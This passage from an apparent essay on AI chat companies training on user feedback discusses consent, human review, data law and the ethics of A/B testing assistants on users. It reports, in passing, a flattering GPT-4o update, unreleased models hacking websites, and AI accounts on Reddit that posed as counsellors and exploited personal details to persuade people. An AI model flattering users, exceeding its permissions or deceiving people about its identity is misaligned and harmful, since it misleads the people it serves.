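| What can it use after a thumb from someone who refused training? | The whole conversation | The whole conversation, without raw files from connected services | The last 24 hours of chats, with uploads and data from connected apps |
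| How long does it keep feedback? | Not stated in its help pages on training | Up to 5 years | Up to 3 years |
| Is there a private mode? | Temporary chat: no training, kept for up to 30 days | Incognito chat: no training on ordinary chats | Temporary chat: no training, kept for 72 hours |

Companies need some context, but probably less than this. Meta's reward model for hearts used the response and at most ten preceding turns. A company could collect only that much, or let people remove messages before they send a rating.

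Meta trains on conversations with its assistant too, and announced the extension of this practice to the EU in *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025). People there can object using a form that covers their interactions with Meta's AI as well as their public posts. Axios' *Meta's AI feasts on user data* (2024) reported that Meta offered no opt-out outside Europe and Brazil, although it promised not to train in future on chats that people had deleted. On 16 December 2025, Meta also began using these conversations in most regions to choose which posts and adverts people see (Meta, 2025). Google says it doesn't use Gemini chats to show adverts.

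Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview* states that when a setting called Privacy Mode is off, the company may store prompts, code and "editor actions" and train on them. The phrase "editor actions" is broad enough to include accepting or rejecting an autocomplete suggestion. Programmers don't rate these suggestions with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, so the only permission they give is through the setting, which individuals choose when they create an account. In *Cursor AI Privacy Settings Guide*, published by a company that sells privacy services, Martisiute (2026) admits to having allowed training by accident.

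Business customers get more protection than individual users. OpenAI doesn't train on content from its business, education and healthcare workspaces by default. Cursor's *Privacy and data* states that Privacy Mode is on by default for teams, and that administrators can stop members from turning it off. Anthropic doesn't train on business accounts by default either, but the business version of its *Is my data used for model training?* states that if an employee rates a response with a thumbs up or down, Anthropic can train on the conversation. This applies even if the conversation contains the employer's secrets. The account's owner can prevent this by disabling ratings.

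Rules for minors are less developed. OpenAI lets a parent or guardian manage the training setting on a teen's account, but only if the account is linked to theirs. In the EU, the only public posts Meta trains on are those shared by adults, but a teenager's conversation with an assistant may be far more personal than a post.

### Does choosing between two answers count as feedback?

OpenAI's help pages give thumbs up or down as an example of feedback and don't mention side-by-side comparisons. Anthropic's privacy policy, as quoted by the policy tracker ConductAtlas, counts "rating an Output" as feedback, also with thumbs as the example. Google's Gemini notice uses the general word "feedback". It is unclear from this wording whether a user who chooses between two side-by-side answers has also submitted the conversation.

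Users who choose between responses would be wise to assume that they have given feedback. OpenAI's comparison screen describes the choice as feedback, and feedback allows the company to use the entire conversation. Google's feedback policy for AI Studio also covers these votes.

The gap matters more for comparisons than for thumbs. Users decide for themselves whether to tap a thumb, but the company decides when to show them two answers, and someone in a hurry may think they have to pick one to continue. OpenAI could remove the doubt by adding a sentence to its help page, and another to the screen, saying whether users have to choose.

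### Who reads the conversations

Cox used leaked internal documents and real prompts for the September 2026 report on OpenAI's contractors. The contractors can receive whole conversations, some of which contain sensitive personal information. OpenAI tries to remove personal details first but has acknowledged that some get through.

The company uses a model called Privacy Filter for this. Constantin notes that, on its page about the filter, OpenAI warns that the model can make mistakes, miss uncommon identifiers and remove too little when it has little context. If it caught 99% of personal details and contractors read 100,000 conversations with five details each, they would still see 5,000 details. Even removing every name and address wouldn't make every conversation anonymous, because a person's job, neighbourhood and illness can together identify them.

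A person who works with the prompts told Cox, of 404 Media, that users wouldn't imagine a contractor analysing their conversations. 404 Media asked OpenAI where it tells users that people may read their chats. OpenAI didn't answer before publication but later pointed to a help page. OpenAI's page on how it uses data to improve models explains that it trains on conversations but doesn't mention human readers.

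Google is more direct, asking people not to enter confidential information that they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. It explains that reviewers judge whether responses were poor, inaccurate or harmful and suggest better ones. It also says that human reviewers can still read conversations when Keep activity is off, to help protect Google and its users. Anthropic told 404 Media that it uses human review for conversations from people who have allowed training, and that it removes account identifiers first.

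### Do users know what they are agreeing to?

Research ethics usually requires that people receive the relevant information, understand it and agree voluntarily. European law adds that they must be able to withdraw.

The companies inform users fairly well, except about comparisons and human readers. Most of the rules are public and in plain language, but they are on help pages rather than next to the button the user is looking at. A help page for OpenAI's developer platform shows a better approach, a feedback form with a note that the company may use the current chat to improve and train models.

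It is harder to establish that users understand what they are told. In *Thumbs up/down appear = Conversation used for training?*, a post on OpenAI's forum, o.auth describes moving from a team account without thumbs buttons to a personal one that had them. The user had turned training off and worried that the buttons meant OpenAI was using the data anyway. Someone replied with a link to instructions for turning training off. Under OpenAI's rules, the buttons have no effect unless the user taps one, in which case that conversation may be used for training even if the setting is off. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT*, a guide to what the training setting doesn't cover, says that most people treat a thumbs up as basic politeness.

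Tran, Lu and colleagues surveyed 300 ChatGPT users in the US and found that 82% considered chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive, a larger share than for email or social media posts. Yet nearly half had discussed their health with a chatbot, and over a third had discussed their finances. These figures don't show whether users misunderstand what happens to their conversations or know and decide that the help is worth the risk.

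### What it costs to refuse

Someone who never opens the settings hasn't necessarily agreed to anything. Anthropic's compulsory question is better than OpenAI's default because every user has to answer it, though this also means interrupting them all. The French comparison site compar:IA can get consent more easily, since its visitors come to compare models and tick a consent box before they start.

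Refusing can also mean losing features. If Gemini users turn off Keep activity, they can't connect Google Workspace or have Gemini carry out tasks in a remote browser. Google may need to store some activity to run these features, but storing a conversation doesn't require training on it. ChatGPT users, for example, can turn off training and keep their chat history.

An option to refuse is also not much use if people can't find it. Saltman, writing for a company that sells privacy software, counted nine steps and three pop-ups on the way from Facebook to Meta's objection form. Nothing in the settings menu pointed to the form.

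Turning off training doesn't stop every use of a conversation. Google states that its Gemini settings don't control whether it processes chats into anonymised data to improve its services. A company can also count how people respond to a new version without training on what they wrote. (Whether it may show them an experimental answer in the first place is a separate question.)

### Taking data back out of a model

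Deleting a conversation does not remove its influence from a model already trained on it. Training spreads the influence of each example across billions of parameters, where it mixes with that of every other example. The certain way to remove one person's data is to retrain the model without it, which is far too expensive to do whenever someone changes their mind.

Withdrawing consent mostly affects future training. Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* states that if a user turns training off, Anthropic stops using their stored chats in new training runs, but the data stays in finished models and in runs that have already started. OpenAI's promise is narrower. It mentions only new conversations, and Notebookcheck found no statement that the opt-out also covers older ones.

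Fast training leaves users less time to withdraw their data before it is used. Cursor can turn programmers' reactions into a new version of its coding agent in about five hours. Someone who turns on Privacy Mode in the evening may already have helped train a version that other people are using.

Measures that protect privacy can make withdrawal harder. Google disconnects chats from people's accounts before sending them to outside reviewers, so it can't delete the reviewed copies when a user deletes their activity. It keeps them for up to three years. Notebookcheck reports that OpenAI erases deleted chats within 30 days unless it has already separated them from the user's account or has to keep them for legal or security reasons. A company could keep a code that lets only the user ask for the unlinked copy. It could also wait a few weeks before training on a rated conversation, though the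 feedback would then be about an older version of the model.

Courts can also limit users' ability to withdraw their data. In its copyright case against OpenAI, *The New York Times* demanded 20 million private ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI objected and said the newspaper had previously tried to take away users' ability to delete their chats.

### People who never clicked

Maya has not tapped anything and may never have used ChatGPT, yet her hospital stay is in a conversation that OpenAI can train on. She has no setting to turn off and probably doesn't know the conversation exists. If she found out and asked for deletion, the company might have no practical way to find her in a chat stored without its author's name.

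Meta acknowledges that its training data may include names and other details that people provide when they use its AI. Naidu (2025) writes in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* that Facebook's policy also covers what other people tell Meta's AI about a user, including messages the user sent to those people.

The companies pass much of the responsibility to users. Google tells people to get permission before recording others in a live conversation with Gemini. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* encourages users not to process personal data with its products at all, but that is hard to follow when someone wants help replying to their sister. Anthropic also uses software to filter or obscure sensitive data. A good filter is more useful to Maya than any setting, because it works even if neither she nor the cyclist knows about it.

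### European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for every use of personal data. Consent is one such basis. It must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, so a company can't infer it from silence or a pre-ticked box. An opt-out setting that a user never touched would not count as consent.

But most training on chats in Europe doesn't depend on consent. Companies can instead rely on "legitimate interests" if they have a lawful purpose, need the data for it, and have checked that the person's rights don't outweigh it. Google relies on this basis to improve its models with Gemini chats, and relies on consent only for features such as Memory and voice recordings. Meta cites the same basis in *Bringing Generative AI Experiences to People in Europe*. The company doesn't need the user's agreement, but the user has a right to object, which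 makes the objection form important. For health information, such as the cyclist's asthma, a company usually needs explicit consent or one of a short list of exceptions.

The European Data Protection Board, through which national regulators agree on common positions, issued an opinion on AI models in December 2024. It accepted that legitimate interests can justify training, but told regulators to consider whether people could reasonably expect their data to be used this way. The cyclist probably expects OpenAI to learn from the answer they rated, but is much less likely to expect it to use the message about Maya.

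The board also said that trained models are not always anonymous. For a model to qualify as anonymous, its developer has to show that anyone trying to extract personal data from it would be very unlikely to succeed. If the developer trained the model unlawfully, its later use of the model may also be unlawful, so companies have a reason to settle questions of permission before training.

Companies also have a duty to inform people, whatever the legal basis. In September 2025, in *EDPS v SRB*, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this duty applies when an organisation collects the data, before it passes anything on, even if the recipient can't tell who the data is about. Constantin concludes that OpenAI can't avoid the duty by removing usernames before contractors see a conversation. The ruling concerned an EU agency that deals with failing banks and didn't address ChatGPT's reviewers, but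 its reasoning fits them well.

### American law

US consumer protection law focuses less on whether users agreed than on whether the company misled or harmed them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices, and it would have a strong case against a company that promised never to train on opted-out chats and did it anyway. A deception case against OpenAI would be harder to make because the company discloses that its opt-out doesn't cover chats users rate with a thumbs up or down. But if few people see that disclosure before they tap, it may not protect OpenAI completely. Some states, including California, also have privacy laws.

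Curi (2026) reports in *Scoop* that on 14 October 2026 the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI subpoenas for documents. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The inquiry grew out of incidents such as unreleased models hacking websites, but the FTC also asked for marketing materials and documents about privacy policies, so it could compare what the companies told users with what they did. On the same day, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. Neither action has produced a ruling on feedback data.

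### Is a thumbs up permission?

The companies can argue that giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down is a deliberate act, that they publish what happens when a user does so, and that anyone who objects can choose not to rate. They also argue that everyone benefits. Anthropic told users that their data would help it detect harmful content, flag fewer harmless conversations and improve Claude's coding and reasoning. More data often helps, but the benefit isn't automatic. OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had been trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

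Critics reply that users can't check what they are agreeing to. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford University, said in ABC News' *AI chatbots and privacy* (2026) that outsiders don't know what companies remove from conversations before training on them, or how they clean the data. OpenAI admits that its own filter misses things.

The critics have the better argument about people who have opted out. Someone who turned training off clearly refused it for all their conversations. A later thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates one response, and reading it as consent to train on the rest is a stretch. For people who knowingly allowed training, giving a rating adds little that they haven't already accepted, except perhaps a longer storage period.

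A company can solve most of these consent problems by asking permission to use the conversation when a user clicks to rate a response. It could also let users send the rating without the conversation. A rating alone would be nearly useless for training a reward model, but the company could still count it in an A/B test. Some users would decline to share the text, so the training data would underrepresent those who care most about privacy. This is a real loss, but the company would lose only data that users didn't want to give.

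For someone who has turned training off, the notice could be as short as this, with the details adjusted to match what the company does:

> **Share this conversation with your rating?** You've turned training off. If you share this conversation, we may use all of it to train our models, and our staff or contractors may read it. We'll remove your account details, but what you wrote could still identify you or someone you mentioned. We'll keep it for up to five years, and we can't take it out of a model once we've trained on it.
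>
> [Send rating only] [Send rating and conversation] [Cancel]

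## Is it acceptable to experiment on users?

Someone who refuses to share any conversations can still be part of an experiment, because the company decides which version of the assistant answers them. For example, the company can give a trial model for two weeks to a user who has turned off training and never rates a response, and count how often they come back.

Companies routinely experiment on their users. Microsoft alone runs 100,000 A/B tests a year, according to Kohavi et al. (2026) in *Power analysis is essential*. *Ethical considerations when companies study and fail to study their customers* notes that companies carry out most studies on customers without asking for consent to the particular study.

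### The case for experimenting

Every launch exposes people to something whose effects the company doesn't fully know. Michelle Meyer and Christopher Chabris made this argument in a 2015 newspaper article quoted in *Please experiment on us* (Collins, 2015). Facebook gave people a new way to share emotional news without knowing how it would affect their moods. The dating site OkCupid recommended dates before it knew whether its algorithm worked. Few people call these launches experiments, because nobody set up a comparison group. In a post for Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center (2015), Meyer calls this the "A/B illusion", the tendency to see risk and unequal power in an experiment but not in an untested change that a powerful organisation imposes on everyone.

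A test also limits how many people get a bad update. Suppose a new version makes each answer worse by 0.1 points, on a scale from useless (0) to perfect (1), and the company takes a week to find out. If 100 million users ask one question each that week, the total loss in quality is 10 million points if the company launches to everyone, but 100,000 if it tests on 1% of them. A test delays a good update for the other 99%, but a week's delay is usually easier to accept than a week of harmful advice. Without a comparison group, the company might take much longer than a week to notice the problem, or might wrongly attribute it to something else, such as school holidays.

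Intuition is a poor substitute for testing changes on users. The education company Pearson tried adding encouraging messages to its maths and computer science software, and gave different schools different versions. The test drew criticism in the press, but it showed that students who got no encouraging messages attempted more problems. If Pearson had relied on intuition, it might have given the messages to every student.

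A test protects people only from harms that the company measures. OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update passed its A/B test because users liked it.

The argument from untested launches is also weaker for exploration. It works when the company could reasonably have given either version to everyone. But an algorithm that chooses answers to make the user's vote as informative as possible might show the cyclist a poem and a one-word answer. No company would launch an assistant that answered like that, so the company can't claim that the cyclist would have faced the same risk anyway.

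### Do people object to the experiment or to what is in it?

In *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019) looked for the A/B illusion in 16 studies with 5,873 participants. In the first, people read about a hospital director who wants doctors to follow a safety checklist that could prevent deadly infections. One group read that the director printed the checklist on doctors' ID badges, another that the director put it on posters, and a third that the director randomly assigned patients to one method or the other. Each participant rated the decision they read about from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate). The average rating was 3.93 for the badges and 4.35 for the posters, but only 2.74 for the experiment.

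The researchers found the same pattern in six of seven other areas, including retirement plans and self-driving cars. They also found it in a scenario about a walk-in clinic where patients already got one of two blood-pressure drugs by chance, depending on which doctor was free. The effect was about 30% smaller there. When the researchers repeated the study with people from another survey platform, the effect was small and just short of statistical significance.

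Participants applied different standards to tests and policies. In the four experiments where the researchers analysed comments, 18% of people judging a test complained that nobody had told or asked the patients. Fewer than 1% of those judging a policy applied to everyone made that complaint, although the stories didn't mention consent in either case.

*Experimentation Aversion* (Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn, 2019) points out that ordinary dislike of one option can look like dislike of experiments. Suppose 30% of guests can't eat dairy and another 30% can't eat peanuts. A plan to serve everyone a dairy dessert will upset the first group, and a plan to serve everyone a peanut dessert will upset the second. A plan to choose at random for each guest will upset both groups, or 60% of guests, because any of them might get the dessert they can't eat, even if nobody minds randomness itself.

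Dietvorst and colleagues reanalysed seven of Meyer and colleagues' nine scenarios, estimating how each person would have rated the policy they hadn't seen. The average rating was 3.48 for the experiments and 3.44 for the policy each person liked less, so the aversion to experiments disappeared. Dietvorst and colleagues also thought the hospital scenario was unfair, because only the version with the experiment revealed that the director had two ways to save lives and was withholding one from each patient.

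In *Critical condition*, Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn (2019) report six studies of their own. When people accepted every policy in a corporate experiment, they accepted the experiment too, even if it involved deception or unequal outcomes. In an interview with Esade, *Why do people hate corporate experiments?*, Simonsohn gives the example of an employer who wants staff to go to the gym. He says people accept a test of paying those who go but reject a test of fining those who don't, because they object to the fine itself.

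Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, answered the statistical criticism by having each of 1,955 people judge both policies and the experiment. In four of five scenarios, the experiment still scored lower than the policy each person liked less:

| Scenario | Less-liked policy (average rating) | Experiment (average rating) | Ranked the experiment best | Ranked the experiment worst |
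|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital checklist | 3.63 | 3.33 | 37% | 46% |
| Drugs at a walk-in clinic | 3.86 | 3.47 | 59% | 37% |
| Consumer genetic testing | 3.65 | 3.17 | 23% | 55% |
| Retirement plans | 3.77 | 3.36 | 34% | 49% |
| Self-driving cars | 3.31 | 3.62 | 42% | 31% |

About 24% of participants objected to the experiment but not to either policy. People were divided, though, and at the walk-in clinic most ranked the experiment first.

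Later studies didn't settle the dispute. For *Aversion to pragmatic randomised controlled trials*, Vogt, Heck and colleagues surveyed 2,149 clinicians and 2,909 laypeople during the COVID-19 pandemic. Depending on the scenario, 28% to 57% rated the experiment below the tested option they liked least. Aversion was weakest for trials of COVID drugs and vaccines, perhaps because people realized that experts didn't yet know the answer.

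Another team, Mazar, Elbæk and Mitkidis, found experiment aversion when they repeated one of the original studies exactly, but not in six studies with altered scenarios. Elbæk argues in Aarhus BSS's *Researchers dismantle research bomb* that the original studies were too narrow to support a general claim. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, reply that the team changed many details at once, so nobody can tell which ones mattered. They add that some of the team's measures did show aversion.

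Some people do seem to object to experiments as such, but how many do so depends heavily on how the experiment is described. This evidence comes from reactions to short stories about hospitals, employers and public policy, and may not carry over to an assistant's answers. Disapproval also doesn't make a test wrong. Either way, companies can benefit from the critics' advice to survey users before a test on whether they would accept each version on its own, and to drop any version they wouldn't.

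### The case against experimenting

The best-known objection to corporate experiments came after Facebook and researchers at Cornell University published a study in 2014. According to *Our Aversion to A/B Testing on Humans Is Dangerous* in Nautilus, they randomly assigned about 700,000 people to a week of feeds with slightly more positive language, slightly more negative language, or no change. People who saw sadder posts wrote slightly more negative ones. In the published paper, the researchers treated users' acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent.

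Simonsohn thinks Facebook's mistake was to promote sad posts, and that doing this to everyone would have angered people even more. That explains only part of the objection, because Facebook also changed people's feeds to see how they would react, and they had no way of knowing it was doing so. A company normally updates a product because it expects the update to be better for its users. If it instead makes a change to learn from their reactions, it uses them as a means to an end.

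This objection is stronger when the company deliberately has its assistant show the cyclist an answer that is predicted to be worse. The company can reply that the cyclist also benefits from what it learned from other users. But this exchange is fair only if the burden is shared among users and the cyclist would accept the arrangement if told about it.

In *Exploring or Exploiting?*, Bird, Barocas and colleagues (2016) apply three principles of research ethics to algorithms that design their own experiments: respect for persons (protecting users' autonomy), beneficence (minimising the risk to users) and justice (distributing that risk fairly). They consider the ethical questions urgent because large populations depend on services such as transport and healthcare, and they warn that some common ways of reducing harm are difficult to apply to these algorithms.

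In an ordinary A/B test of two welcome messages, a reviewer can read both before any user does. A chat assistant that explores writes new responses to each prompt and may choose one because its prediction of how people will react is uncertain. A reviewer can't approve that response in advance, only the rule for choosing responses and the limits on that rule.

Linnet Taylor argues in *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation* (Issues in Science and Technology) that companies are releasing generative AI as an experiment on society, without the checks that apply to medicine. Those checks include the Nuremberg Code of 1947, which followed Nazi medical experiments, and the Belmont Report of 1979, which followed the Tuskegee syphilis study. Taylor also objects that much current regulation makes individuals responsible for AI safety even though they are the subjects of the experiment.

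Taylor agrees with Meyer and Chabris that an ordinary launch is an experiment. Meyer and Chabris conclude from this that people should object less to tests, while Taylor concludes that authorities should scrutinise launches more. A regulator could act on both conclusions by letting companies compare versions freely as long as every version met a safety standard.

### Which research rules apply to companies

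In the United States, the main rules for research on people are in a federal policy called the Common Rule. It generally requires informed consent and advance review by an institutional review board (IRB), a committee that weighs the risks to participants. The policy covers research that federal agencies conduct or fund, so a company that funds its own tests of a chat assistant is usually not covered. But Maryland law extends the federal rules to all research on people in the state, whoever funds it. Separate federal rules cover tests of drugs and medical devices, including those run by companies.

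*An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* states that social media platforms rarely tell people about A/B tests and that no protections exist for them as research subjects. It also describes the risk as usually minimal, because most tests compare messages or formats.

Applying the Common Rule to chat companies might change less than critics hope. Vogt and colleagues note that IRBs usually waive consent for low-risk trials that would be impractical if every participant had to consent. A test of shorter answers might well get such a waiver. The main gain would be that someone outside the product team would have to review the risks before the test began.

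Universities normally require review of research whether or not the government funds it, but research done with a company can go unreviewed. Cornell's board decided it didn't need to review the Facebook study because Facebook had run the experiment and Cornell's researchers had worked only with the results. The study therefore appeared in a scientific journal without a university board having approved the experiment.

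The consumer protection and data protection laws that do bind companies don't generally require an independent ethics review before an A/B test.

### A covert experiment on Reddit

Academic researchers can also behave worse than companies. Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team from the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with their opinions. The team's software inferred users' age, gender, ethnicity and politics from their past posts. For each discussion, AI models wrote sixteen replies, another model picked the best, and an AI account posted it. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of these comments.

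In about 43% of the comments, the AI claimed an identity or a personal experience. Some accounts posed as professionals such as trauma counsellors. The researchers told the forum's moderators on 17 March, after the experiment had ended, and users found out on 26 April. Reddit's chief legal officer called the team's actions "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Reddit banned the accounts, and the lead researcher received a formal warning.

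Picking the best of sixteen responses, as the Zurich team did, is harmless in itself, and Google DeepMind's exploration experiment also started from sixteen. The Zurich team did wrong by deceiving people about whom they were talking to and using their personal details to change their minds. Someone in a ChatGPT A/B test at least knows that an AI is answering and has asked it for help.

That difference shrinks if a company tests which version of its assistant is better at keeping people talking or selling them something. Users would know they were talking to an AI, but not that it was trying to influence them. Such a test could also break the law. Jaidka and Ahmed note that the EU's AI Act prohibits systems that use purposely manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour and impair their ability to make informed decisions.

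### How far the medical analogy goes

Doctors can ethically assign patients to treatments at random when experts don't know which treatment is better, a condition ethicists call equipoise. Comparing the short cycling answer with the long one with a surf warning meets this condition if the company doesn't know which one helps more.

Uncertainty about which of two answers is better isn't enough to justify showing them to users if a third is known to be better than both. A doctor couldn't justify a trial of two drugs on the grounds that nobody knew which was better if everyone knew that a third worked better than either. The same objection applies to showing users the poem and the one-word answer, because every reward model scored both below the other two answers.

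Equipoise can also end during a trial. In many large drug trials, an independent committee reviews early results and can stop the trial if one treatment is doing harm. But if a team checks the results five times and stops as soon as a standard test crosses the 5% threshold, the chance of finding a difference that isn't there rises from 5% to about 14%. Trial statisticians therefore require stronger evidence to stop a trial early.

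A chatbot company should require strong evidence before it declares a new version better, but much less before it stops a test that may be causing harm. Stopping a harmless test by mistake only delays an update, and the company can move people back to the old version within minutes.

Quick tests can miss long-term effects, though. *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale* points out that medical trials often need much longer follow-up than technology tests. A two-week test can show that people like a more affectionate assistant, but not whether they come to depend on it over the following year.

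Patients in a clinical trial may get a promising drug early, along with closer medical attention. Users in an A/B test get at most a somewhat better answer, and nobody checks how they are doing. Those who keep using the assistant also benefit from what the company learns, but those who leave because of a bad test version do not.

The analogy fits some tests better than others. Changing the length of answers about cycling is like moving a hospital's safety poster, but changing how an assistant responds to someone who mentions suicide is much closer to testing a treatment and deserves similar care.

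### Who bears the cost

Exploration makes some people worse off so that others can have better answers later. The burdens roughly even out if everyone takes a turn, but not if the same people always do the exploring.

Moving users to the better version partway through a test means fewer people get the worse one, but early users face a higher risk than later ones. Suppose 10,000 people use an assistant during a test of two versions, one of which turns out to be worse. An even split gives 5,000 people the worse version. If the company instead moves to a 90:10 split in favour of the better version after the first 2,000 users, only about 1,800 people get the worse one, and more than half of them are among those first 2,000. Each early user had a 50% chance of getting it, compared with 10% for each later user.

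A company may also be tempted to try riskier versions on free users, because they have no subscription to cancel. Some of these users would think this a fair exchange for a free product if they knew about it. The practice is harder to defend if paying customers then get the improvement first. The results also may not apply to paying customers, who may use the assistant for different work.

Speakers of less common languages face a different problem, because a company needs about as many votes to learn about a small group as about a large one. Suppose an assistant has 100 million users who write in English and 100,000 who write in Icelandic, and the company wants to compare two styles of answer, worth 0.80 and 0.79. Under the same assumptions as the earlier examples, about 53% of users would choose the better style, and the company would need about 2,600 comparisons in each language.

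| | English | Icelandic |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 100 million | 100,000 |
| Comparisons needed | 2,600 | 2,600 |
| Chance that a user sees one | 1 in 38,000 | 1 in 38 |
| Comparisons if Icelandic speakers had the same chance as English speakers | 2,600 | About 3 |

An Icelandic speaker is a thousand times as likely to see a comparison. Equal chances would produce about three Icelandic votes, too few for the company to learn anything from, and could leave Icelandic speakers with the worse style.

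The heavier burden can be worth it. The user loses about 0.035 per comparison, mostly from reading a second answer, so 2,600 comparisons add up to a loss of about 91. If the company then switches to a style worth 0.01 more per answer, Icelandic speakers as a group recover that loss after about 9,100 answers, or within a day if each of them asks one question a day. Someone who saw one comparison recovers their own loss after four answers. This argument doesn't hold if the company uses the Icelandic votes mainly to improve its answers in English.

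Experiments pose the greatest risk to users in distress. If one user in 1,000 is in a crisis, a test on 1% of ChatGPT's billion weekly users includes about 10,000 people in crisis. A version that badly hurts those 10,000 but slightly helps everyone else could still improve the average result. The company therefore has to examine results for users in crisis separately, although their votes may not reveal the harm.

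### Visible comparisons and silent tests

Comparing two answers side by side takes the cyclist's time, but it also lets them know that the company is trying something out. They can see that the answers disagree about the jacket, keep the better one and, if the company allows it, decline to vote.

A silent A/B test takes no extra time, but users aren't told about it. If the trial version leaves out the rip currents, the cyclist has no second answer that mentions them. If a company gives half its paying customers a model that spends less time thinking, some of them will spend an hour rewriting their prompts, not knowing that the company has changed the product.

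If a change is small and either test group would happily accept it, testing it without telling users is probably kinder than repeatedly asking them questions. If the trial version could mislead people or remove something they rely on, the company should tell them. The objection to telling them is that their expectations would distort their ratings.

Companies can avoid most of that problem by explaining the test afterwards. The health communication overview recommends this debriefing when telling people in advance would distort an experiment. Zong and Matias (2022), in *Bartleby*, write that the lack of consent or debriefing in online research has caused widespread public distrust. They designed a system that debriefs participants and asks for their views. An assistant could list past tests in its settings, with the dates and what changed, so the cyclist could find out why its advice got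 worse in March. A debriefing comes too late for anyone who has already acted on a bad answer, so it can't justify a dangerous test.

### Safeguards and the objections to them

A company can start by asking for volunteers. The NIH Collaboratory, a US programme that supports clinical trials in everyday care, suggests telling patients that nobody knows whether A or B is better and asking them to help find out. OpenAI has said it will try an opt-in phase for some models. But volunteers differ from everyone else. Meyer and colleagues point out that people who dislike experiments may be less likely to sign up and more likely to drop out. A company could try the riskiest changes on volunteers first, then run a random test of the changes that pass, with an opt-out for people who never want to take part.

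Excluding sensitive topics, such as medical emergencies and suicide, from experiments protects the people who could suffer most, but it could leave them with an outdated version of the system. The software that detects these topics will also miss some conversations. If it recognised 95% of 10,000 people in crisis, 500 would still be in the test. For these topics, experts should first compare responses to stored or invented conversations, and the company should release a new version only when the experts judge it at least as safe as the current one.

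A limit on how bad an explored response may be would rule out the poem. For example, if the system could try only responses whose average score was within one point of the best, it could choose only between the short answer (2) and the long one (1.5).

However, this rule depends on the same scores that exploration is supposed to correct. If the models had wrongly given the surf warning 0.5, the rule would block it and users could never correct the mistake by voting. Experts should therefore check a sample of blocked responses. The company should also limit how many exploratory responses each person gets, because the average loss can be low even if some people repeatedly get bad responses.

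Internal review is the closest substitute for an IRB. The workload is manageable, although companies may object that they run too many tests. Spending an hour on each of Microsoft's 100,000 annual tests would take about 56 full-time reviewers, and most tests need far less time. Companies could use a short form to approve minor changes, such as a new button colour, and refer any test that involves health, children, emotions or persuasion to reviewers.

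The more serious objection is that reviewers who work for the company may give in to it. OpenAI released its flattering update even though some of its expert testers had doubts. Independent review doesn't guarantee a good result. A university ethics committee had reviewed the ChangeMyView project in advance. Reviewers need the power to stop a test, at least one should come from outside the company, and any executive who overrules them should have to give written reasons.

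Publishing the results lets outsiders check whether a test was worth its downsides for users. Meta's paper on heart reactions, for example, showed that one trial version had become 16% less helpful. But publishing also exposes companies to criticism. According to Simonsohn, several companies stopped running experiments with academics after the reaction to Facebook's study, and Meyer and colleagues warn that fear of objections may lead organisations to experiment in secret. If every large AI assistant company had to publish a yearly list of its substantial tests, including the failures, none would be singled out for disclosing. Each entry could give the number of people exposed, what changed for them and why the test ended. Companies could delay details that would help competitors or people trying to get around their safeguards.
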